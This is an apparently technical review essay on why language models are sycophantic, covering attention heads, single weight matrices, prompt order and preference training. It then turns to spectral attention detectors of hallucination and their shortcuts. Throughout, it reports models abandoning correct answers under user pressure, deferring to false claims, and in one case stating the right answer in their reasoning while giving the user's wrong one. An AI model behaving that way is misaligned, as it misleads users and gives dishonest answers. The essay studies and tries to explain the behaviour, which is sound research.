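One claim is that sycophancy follows from the transformer's design. Another is that particular attention heads or weights in a trained model produce it. A third is that models learn it when developers train them on human approval.

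Finding the attention heads or weights responsible for sycophancy doesn't show that the transformer architecture causes it, because everything a trained model does depends on some of its weights. Researchers can also locate weights that help a model recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but that fact comes from the training data, not the architecture.

### Heads that attend to the user's doubt

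Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested two small models, Gemma-3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on questions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the user expressed doubt with words such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma then abandoned 40.7 per cent of its correct answers and Llama 51.7 per cent.

They then trained linear probes to distinguish cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was right 99.6 per cent of the time at layer 15, and one on the feed-forward blocks reached 97.3 per cent. Among the attention heads, only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy. In the paper's example, the answer that gives in opens with an apology and the firm one doesn't, so a probe applied to the answers could separate them by wording alone.

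A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Genadi and colleagues therefore pushed the activations away from the direction that the probe had linked to giving in. As a control, they also pushed them in random directions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| Change | Gemma-3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
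| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Attention heads, probe's direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks, probe's direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe's direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models and clearly beat the random-push placebo, although in Llama the placebo alone produced about a third of the improvement. The benefit shrank on other questions. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma's rate fell only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent. On MMLU, steering Llama did no better than the system prompt.

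Genadi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate and the 32 whose probes were least accurate. During the second answer, the heads linked to sycophancy concentrated on the later part of the dialogue, which contained the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the other heads spread their attention more evenly. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in Llama 2 13B, where the heads linked to sycophancy gave extra attention to "I don't think that's right". Those heads also gave a lot of attention to the rest of the text, so they do more than process the user's doubt.

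The attention pattern suggests that the model gives in because it attends too much to the user's doubt and too little to its own earlier answer. But the steering experiment didn't test this, because it added a vector to the heads' outputs without changing what those heads attended to. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as a correlation, citing Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter. The doubt was also always the user's latest message, so these heads might respond to disagreement, to recent text, or to both.

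### How an opinion displaces the right answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which the user gives a wrong answer before asking the question. Seven models of similar size answered MMLU questions after a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, they chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

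To find where the opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues applied the final output step to earlier layers, as Venkatesh did for counting. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's was strongly ahead. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. "Overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, because the right answer was never strongly ahead when the prompt contained an opinion.

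They also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, inserting activations from a run without the opinion cut sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer of the model, and in Qwen2.5 7B at layer 27 of 28. By then the network has nearly finished computing its answer, so the swap mostly transfers that answer. A swap around layer 16 would reveal more about how the opinion changes the answer.

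Some of the effect may come from models repeating a letter they have just seen, rather than from deference. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". This sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Such repetition would look like sycophancy in Wang and colleagues' test.

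Whether users called themselves beginners or professors made little difference. It changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and the models' internal representations of the different expertise levels largely overlapped. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) also found little effect of expertise across 14 models and 42,000 questions. They found larger effects from how confidently the prompt stated the opinion and who was named as its source.

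### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, 2026) makes the most specific claim about where sycophancy is located. It traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix in one feed-forward block in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The method uses the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and the others by 2 or less, the first direction dominates its output. The method might compress that direction by reducing the 10 to 9 and leaving the other values unchanged. It requires no further training and no examples of sycophantic behaviour.

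The more Noël compressed the dominant directions, the less often the models chose the user's answer. Amplifying them produced sycophancy on otherwise neutral prompts. *Belief Without Justification*, a related paper on the same kind of weight surgery, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points from compression and an increase of 18 points from amplification.

Noël computes a signal-to-noise ratio from each layer's singular values and uses it to choose which layer to change before running any behavioural test. The ratio also limits the strength of the change, α, which must stay far below 1 divided by the ratio. For a ratio of 20, α must be far below 0.05. Heavier compression damaged other abilities, but in one model, Gemma 4 E2B, the surgery both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

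This result is about learned weights, although it uses the same mathematics as many theorems about the architecture. The theorems on rank collapse concern the attention matrix, which the softmax forces to take averages however the model is trained. Each layer also has a feed-forward matrix, which the architecture does not constrain in this way. Training determines which layer's matrix matters for sycophancy and which directions dominate that matrix. *Belief Without Justification* attributes the behaviour to instruction tuning, which pulls the same weights towards both truthfulness and compliance.

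The eleventh model, Mistral 7B v0.3, provides the best evidence that the architecture plays a role. Its behaviour was spread across the spectrum, as the singular values had predicted. According to *Belief Without Justification*, it was the only model in the set in which every layer attends to a sliding window of nearby tokens. But Mistral also had its own training data and post-training, so a single exception can't show that the window caused the difference. Applying the same diagnosis to the base versions of all eleven models would show whether the behaviour was concentrated in the dominant directions before instruction tuning.

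### Different studies, different places

Noël's result is hard to reconcile with that of Genadi and colleagues, who found that steering feed-forward blocks barely worked. The two studies used different models, and Noël changed weights while Genadi and colleagues changed activations. They may also have measured different behaviours, since a model can agree with an opinion in the prompt without giving up an answer it has already stated. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also separates agreement from praise. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) adds another location, about 3 per cent of the internal features of two Gemma 2 models, selected across several layers.

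These accounts could all be partly right if several parts of a model contribute to sycophancy. But pushing a model's activations along a direction can change its output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, so the accounts could also be partly wrong. Either way, the location of sycophancy seems to vary between trained models, which would be odd if their shared architecture determined it.

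### Sycophancy as too much of a useful ability

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the parts of a model responsible for sycophancy also let it revise its answers when the context contains new information, such as a corrected date or the result of a database search. A useful model needs this ability, but in their view sycophancy occurs when the same process gives a user's unsupported opinion too much weight.

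One study tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on questions they normally got right. A false claim influenced the models far more when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. If the models had agreed merely to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user wouldn't see the answer.

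Models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also adopted fewer from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and 27 per cent of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent respectively. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus also rejected correct ones. Shapira and colleagues set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This left performance on standard benchmarks largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

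This narrows what the architecture could explain. A transformer needs attention to use information from the context in its answer, so attention makes possible both sycophancy and learning from a user's well-founded corrections. The difference between Opus and Sonnet shows how much the amount of updating can vary between models from the same company.

### Moving the false claim to the end

Recency bias is the most promising candidate for an architectural explanation of sycophancy. If residual connections and positional encodings favour recent tokens, as theories of position bias suggest, a false claim should influence the answer more when it appears just before the answer than when it appears earlier in the prompt.

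*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that present the same text in different orders. Each prompt contained an MMLU question, a short biography of an invented expert and the expert's wrong answer. There were 285 questions with three wrong answers each, which gave 855 prompts for each order. The table shows how often five models followed the expert.

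| Model | Claim earlier | Claim at the end | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 34% | 36% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 67% | 76% | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 60% | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76% | 85% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 63% | 6.5 |

Deference rose in all five models when the order of the prompt changed but its words did not. A recency account predicts this kind of result, but the paper's descriptions of what moved are inconsistent. In the main text, the claim moves from before the question to after it. In an appendix, the question comes first in both orders, and only the biography and the claim swap places. If the appendix is right, the claim moved by no more than a sentence or two, and the biography no longer separated it from the answer.

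Even if the main text is right, recency isn't the only architectural explanation. When the claim "The correct answer is A" follows the question, its tokens can attend to the question and the text of option A. The causal mask prevents this when the claim comes first. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the claim after the question and adding neutral text between the claim and the model's answer. The recency explanation predicts less deference as the neutral text gets longer, while the mask explanation predicts no such decline.

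Training mattered more than the order. In the same experiment, the instruction-tuned Llama models followed the expert 25 to 40 points more often than their base versions, which have the same architecture. The order effect was nearly four times as large in the base version of Llama 3.1 as in that of Llama 3.0, although the two models have almost identical designs.

Nguyen and colleagues also reduced deference by steering the models, in the best case from 96 to 25 per cent. In their best settings, four of the five models scored between 24 and 26 per cent. A model choosing at random among four options would score about the same, because its answer would match the expert's a quarter of the time. A model that ignored the expert and answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly would score about 13 per cent. The drop in deference alone therefore doesn't show that the steered models went back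 to using their knowledge.

Other evidence on recency is thin. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compares sycophancy to other effects of prompt wording, including an earlier finding that models favour answers near the end of the prompt, but does not test the connection. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and still found high rates of agreement, so an opinion doesn't have to come last to influence the model's answer.

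Yao and colleagues moved the sentence "I think the answer is X" from the start of the prompt to a reply after the model had answered. The share of correct answers that post-trained models abandoned for X rose from 12–52 per cent to 61–100 per cent. A strong recency effect could explain this rise, but recency alone doesn't predict the difference between two versions of Mistral with the same architecture. After the reply, the base version still kept its most firmly held answers, while the post-trained version abandoned nearly all of them.

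### Attention budgets, apologies and merging tokens

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) bases an explanation of sycophancy on the fact that more attention to one part of the text leaves less for the rest. It divides the attention on authority words, such as "Nobel laureate", by the attention on factual words, such as "data indicate". This ratio rises as a prompt puts more pressure on the model, and the paper concludes that authority cues draw attention away from the facts.

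The ratio of attention on authority words to attention on factual words could rise partly because the prompt contains more authority words. If a model attends equally to every word, a prompt with 2 authority words and 10 factual ones has a ratio of 0.2, and increasing the authority words to 6 raises it to 0.6. If stronger pressure means more authority words, attention per word would be a better measure. The argument also needs an experiment that changes the attention to these words and counts wrong answers, with a placebo change for comparison.

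The word "attention" doesn't always refer to the mechanism. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 maths problems with a wrong hint. In one case the model worked out that 15 integers have a square below 50, noted that the user's hint of 7 was incorrect, and answered 7. Chang calls this "attention capture", but the evidence is the model's written reasoning, not its attention weights. The case shows that a model can state the right answer in its written reasoning and still give the user's wrong answer.

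Phan (2026), in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, starts from the fact that each word a language model writes becomes part of the context for the next. After "You're right, I apologise", changing the answer is a more natural continuation than defending the old one. Phan proposes that early confident words commit a model in this way and that post-training makes the commitment hard to reverse. This would fit Genadi and colleagues' observation that the model attends to its own apology. Phan lists twelve predictions with conditions that would refute them, but says the core ones are untested.

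No published study appears to test whether rank collapse or oversmoothing causes sycophancy, or to derive sycophancy from either. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes repeated attention as a process that can only bring representations closer together. Even if this were true of complete models, it wouldn't explain agreement with the user, because a collapsed model would lose information about the user's opinion too. To test a milder version of this explanation, researchers could measure how similar the representations of the opinion and question tokens become, reduce that similarity, and check whether the model agrees with the user less often than after an equally strong change elsewhere.

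### How training on approval amplifies agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human raters, and the preference models trained on their choices, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one. Training a chatbot to earn high ratings would then teach it to agree with users.

This explanation got wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues recount that critics had condemned the model for uncritically mirroring users' sentiments, even when they were inaccurate or harmful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. The episode is weak evidence about mechanisms because outsiders couldn't examine the model. Still, an update to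 an existing model normally changes its weights and not its architecture, so the episode is an example of training making a model noticeably more sycophantic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also work out when preference training should have this effect. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for replies that people would prefer, while keeping it close to its starting point. For a prompt x and a reply y, the ideal result is

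π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the model's original probability of giving the reply, r is the reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a user believes something false, and the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting and β is 2, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the model then agrees 65 per cent of the time. If correcting earns one point more instead, agreement falls to 3 per cent. Because this kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has, a model that originally agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time after training with the reward that favours agreement.

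In general, the change in sycophancy on a prompt is

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is taken over the original model's replies. With weak training, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies earn more on average. With strong training, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose correcting the user always earns 1 point, while agreeing earns 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average for agreeing is only 0.5, so weak training with β = 0.1 makes the model agree less. With β = 1, it agrees more.

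The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report that rewards in their experiments often favoured agreement and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. The derivation does not involve attention, so the same result would hold for a recurrent network or any other system that assigns probabilities to replies.

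Reward models favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 12 to 87 per cent of the cases they had previously judged correctly. Removing the direction associated with agreement helped in many cases, but it raised one model's rate of switching on maths questions from 76 to 89 per cent.

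### Following sycophancy through training

If human approval is the main cause, sycophancy should increase mostly during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The first test measured how often a model gave up correct answers when the user argued back. The second measured agreement with the user's opinions, where 50 per cent is neutral. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting their assumptions when they ask for advice. All scores are percentages.

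| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
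| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in social sycophancy had already occurred by the end of training on example answers. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo's agreement with opinions. It came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

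Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a direction linked to sycophancy inside each model. Example answers and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

This doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the preference data scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues also point out that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. The small models could therefore have learned a tendency to agree from those examples.

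The results also seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly kept their answers when challenged. In the table, base models abandon more correct answers than the models trained from them. But Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and a series of rebuttals that later added reasons and citations. Base models also wrote more malformed replies, which are harder to judge.

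Part of the disagreement in the wider literature comes from measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the effect of the user's suggestion exceeds the lead of the model's own answer. If the right answer leads by 1 unit of log-probability and the suggestion reduces that lead by 2, the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 5, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion still reduces the lead by 2. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied these leads by roughly 2 to 20, which can make a model look less sycophantic than it is.

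Their results for separate training stages are also mixed. In Tülu 3, the version trained only on example answers caved most often under a bare objection, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, caving increased at every stage. The effect of preference training evidently depends on the training recipe, as the formula of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia would predict if only some rewards favour agreement.

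Even if preference training doesn't cause a model's sycophancy, the cause could be training on ordinary text or example answers rather than the architecture. Yao and colleagues found deference in base models, but those models gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. An untrained network can't tell the two apart, so the models must have learned at least that distinction from text. Models also give extra weight to any option they have just read, whoever mentioned it, and this is a better candidate for an effect of the architecture. Testing it would require training models with different architectures on the same data and comparing how much mentioning an option shifts each model's answers.

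## Attention spectra as signals of hallucination

Chatbots are usually as fluent when they invent a publication as when they cite a real one, so researchers have looked for warning signs inside the model. One approach treats each attention matrix as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, and computes its spectrum. Several detectors built this way predict hallucinations better than chance, but it is much less clear whether the spectrum is related to why models hallucinate.

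### From attention matrix to graph

In an attention graph, each token is a point, and each link's weight is the share of attention that one token gives another. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A contains the link weights and D is a diagonal matrix with a total or average weight for each token.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, base D on the attention that a token receives. They average each column of the attention matrix over the token itself and all later tokens, the only ones that can attend to it. In "dogs chase cats", "dogs" receives 1, 1/4 and 1/4, an average of 1/2. The averages for "chase" and "cats" are 5/8 and 1/4. Subtracting the attention matrix gives this Laplacian:

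| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| chase | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| cats | −1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |

As with the attention matrix, the zeros above the diagonal make the eigenvalues equal to the diagonal entries, which are −1/2, −1/8 and 0. Each is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that the average attention received is the sink score, a standard measure of how strongly a token acts as an attention sink.

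The same shortcut applies to LLM-Check, a detector that Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024. Its attention score uses the logarithm of the attention matrix's determinant. Because the matrix is triangular, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so the score is the average logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. For the three-token example, the score is about −0.56.

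*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses a Laplacian that captures more of the graph's overall structure. Averaging the attention matrix with its mirror image gives each pair of tokens one undirected link. In the example, "dogs" has a link of 1/8 to each of the other tokens, and the link between "chase" and "cats" is 1/4. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 3/8 and 5/8. The smallest is always 0. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is, and would also be 0 if the other tokens did not attend to "dogs".

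Each eigenvector is a pattern over the tokens. The pattern for 3/8 contrasts "dogs" with the other two, and the pattern for 5/8 contrasts "chase" with "cats", the most strongly linked pair. Patterns with larger eigenvalues change more sharply between linked tokens, much as faster vibrations have higher frequencies. Noël also measures the high-frequency energy ratio, which is the share of the tokens' vectors that lies in the half of these patterns with the larger eigenvalues.

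### Detectors and their scores

For their detector, LapEigvals, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues train a simple classifier on the largest Laplacian eigenvalues from every head in every layer, using answers that GPT-4o mini has labelled as right or wrong. The table shows AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

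| Features | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check's attention score, untrained | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Log-determinants of each head, trained | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Eigenvalues of attention matrix, trained | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Eigenvalues of Laplacian, trained | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

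Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples. LLM-Check performs close to chance, but a classifier trained on the same quantity for each head separately reaches 0.75 to 0.84. Using the Laplacian adds 0.02 to 0.05 on five of the six datasets. The importance of labels agrees with *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which proves that reliable detection is possible when the detector is trained on both correct and incorrect statements, labelled as such.

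The 2026 successor, SinkProbe, drops the self-attention term and uses only the sink scores. It gave the best results in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by around 1 per cent. So the eigenvalues weren't essential, and a plain average of attention weights did slightly better. The signal also seemed strongest for sinks with unusually large value vectors.

Binkowski and colleagues also trained LapEigvals on one dataset and tested it on another. Its performance dropped about as much as the other attention-based detectors' did, and all of them transferred poorly to TruthfulQA.

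Other detectors process the graph differently. *HalluZig* (2026), for example, averages the heads in each layer, keeps only the strongest links and tracks how the graph's shape changes from layer to layer.

### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël tested the symmetric version on 454 mathematical proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. People had written the 154 valid ones, and models had written the 300 that Lean rejected. Noël ran seven models on the proofs, and the detector compared one spectral measure from one layer with a threshold. When Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold on separate data, the detector was right 82.8 to 85.9 per cent of the time, against about 57 per cent for always answering "invalid".

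A threshold tuned on Llama 3.1 8B was right only 49 to 52 per cent of the time on three other models. The signal was also much weaker for informal mathematics, where accuracy on a balanced set was 68.4 per cent.

In the main comparison, people wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, so the effect of validity can't be separated from that of authorship. To separate the two, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. This raised the high-frequency ratio in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.331 to 0.378, only about 40 per cent of the way to the average of 0.450 for the models' invalid proofs. Some of the remaining gap may reflect who wrote the proofs, though the models' proofs may also have contained worse mistakes.

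The labels are also a problem. Noël changed 33 to 51 labels per model from invalid to valid after the detector's results had differed from Lean's. Some changes were clearly right. For instance, Lean had timed out on a correct proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. But correcting labels only where they differ from the detector's results is bound to raise the detector's measured accuracy. In an audit of 51 such proofs, about 14 per cent were incomplete and contained a statement that the attempt had failed.

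Noël also argues that the architecture determines which spectral measure works best. The evidence comes from Mistral 7B, the only model tested that uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. But four fifths of the proofs had 400 tokens or fewer, too short for the window to exclude anything. If the window made a difference, it probably did so by changing what the model learned in training.

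Results differ even on whether higher spectral entropy indicates valid reasoning or errors. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the tokens' vectors are spread over the graph's patterns. Noël describes higher entropy as a sign of valid reasoning, while *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) finds higher entropy in hallucinations when models use software tools. In Noël's own results for Llama 3.2 3B, valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 and higher entropy in layer 27.

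### Answer length and other shortcuts

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, and attention spectra change with length. If every token attended evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, its attention to itself would be a tenth for the tenth token and a hundredth for the hundredth. LLM-Check's attention score would then be about −1.5 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.6 for one of 100, whether or not the text was true.

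In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) measured how much answer length affects hallucination detection, using true and false answers supplied with three benchmarks. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Controlling for length lowered the detectors' scores by up to 0.28. The strongest graph-based features still reached 0.62 to 0.84, but every method was close to chance on TruthfulQA.

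A feature could achieve those scores whether its high or low values indicated hallucination, and the direction depended on the dataset. False answers were associated with attention concentrated on too few tokens on HaluEval, but with attention spread too widely on MedHallu. A detector calibrated on one benchmark could therefore flag true answers instead of false ones on the other.

Dahlem and colleagues also prove that a broad class of spectral detectors can't distinguish a graph from the same graph with all its links reversed. This matters less for chatbots, because the causal mask already fixes the direction of every link. Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals in this class, but its formula treats giving and receiving attention differently. In the three-token example, its eigenvalues are −1/2, −1/8 and 0 before the links are reversed, and 0, −1/4 and 1/12 afterwards.

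The LapEigvals study used answers that the models had written themselves, so the figure of 0.96 for length doesn't apply to it directly. But *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) found that length is also a problem with such answers. Many studies had used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and labelled low-scoring answers as hallucinations. A long answer scores badly on ROUGE even if it is correct, so a detector could do well just by responding to length.

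Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE with judgements by GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human raters. The table shows AUROC for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |

The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9 per cent, but it calculates this as a share of the new score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31 per cent. Eigenscore and effective rank are spectral measures of a model's internal vectors rather than of its attention matrices. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral. When the prompt included worked examples, the length of a single Mistral answer detected hallucinations about as well as Eigenscore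 did, with average scores of 0.693 for length and 0.694 for Eigenscore.

LapEigvals avoids the problem with ROUGE because its labels also came from GPT-4o mini. However, its published comparisons don't include a length-only baseline, so it is hard to know how much of its score depends on length.

Detectors can also score well by relying on how answers are worded. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors and found that a baseline using only the words of the answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, where models had written freely from source documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Most of these detectors use the residual stream, so these results don't directly test LapEigvals. Two trained probes reached about 0.91 on another set of freely written answers, which suggests that models' internal states carry some information about hallucination.

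### The statistical explanation

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination without referring to attention. They argue that ordinary training objectives would lead models to make errors even if the training text contained none. Their analysis doesn't depend on the transformer or on next-word prediction.

A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but no rule connects a person's name to their birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how often a base model will be wrong. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays.

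Grading can then preserve the habit of guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and "I don't know" scores better. The same incentives would apply to a recurrent network as to a transformer.

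The theory has to define a fact without checking it against the world. *Innovation* (2026) describes the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, while repeating one of its errors would not. This simplification is reasonable for studying what a model can learn from its data, but users mean something different by hallucination.

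The statistical account and the spectral detectors could both be right, since the first predicts which questions are likely to cause hallucinations and the second measure the model's attention as it answers them. If a model never learned a scientist's birthday, for example, that gap might cause both the wrong date and unusual attention, because the model has nothing to retrieve.

### Correlate, cause or consequence

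In that example, the unusual spectrum only correlates with the hallucination. It would be a cause if the prompt contained the date and the model got it wrong because it did not attend to the date. It would be a consequence if the model wrote the wrong date first and its attention changed as it elaborated on the mistake.

The main detectors can't distinguish these cases. LapEigvals uses attention from the whole text, including the answer, so its signal may partly come from words written after the error. In the SinkProbe study, the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, but the lower a sink ranked, the more likely it was to be in the answer. Computing the features before the model writes its first word would rule out the possibility that the attention pattern is a consequence of the error, but the two could still have a common cause.

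The experiments by Noël and by Dahlem and colleagues are even further from showing a cause, because their models processed finished proofs or answers without generating any text. The models' attention can't have caused errors that were already there.

A detector can be useful even if it does not identify a cause. When Noël used the high-frequency ratio to choose among 16 attempted proofs by Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen proof was correct 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.8 per cent for proofs chosen by the model's own probabilities. Noël also reports that experiments disabling attention heads link the signal to induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. These experiments help to locate the signal, but Noël describes the method as "diagnostic, not causal".

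The closest thing to a causal test comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) proposes reducing their hallucinations by editing spectral components inside attention. It reports a preliminary experiment with a frequency filter on the models' internal vectors. As the filter setting changed, performance was stable at first, then declined and finally collapsed. The experiment shows that the models need some of these components, but a general collapse is weak evidence about hallucination in particular. The paper's spectrum also describes the content of the vectors, whereas LapEigvals measures the attention graph.

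No published experiment appears to have changed a text-only model's attention spectrum and then measured its truthfulness. Binkowski and colleagues suggest disabling heads or discouraging sinks during training to see whether hallucinations become rarer. A useful test would also include, as a control, an equally strong change to attention that leaves the sink scores unchanged, and would compare the number of false statements in answers of similar length.

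## Proofs that transformers must fail, and what later models did

Spectral detectors look for signs of error in one trained model, but some researchers have argued from general principles that every transformer, or even every language model, must fail at certain things. Some of these arguments are several years old, so we can test them against later models. The mathematics has mostly held up, but the forecasts have often been wrong because they relied on premises that the mathematics doesn't establish.

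### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the simplest of these arguments at a debate in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model is one that writes token by token. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

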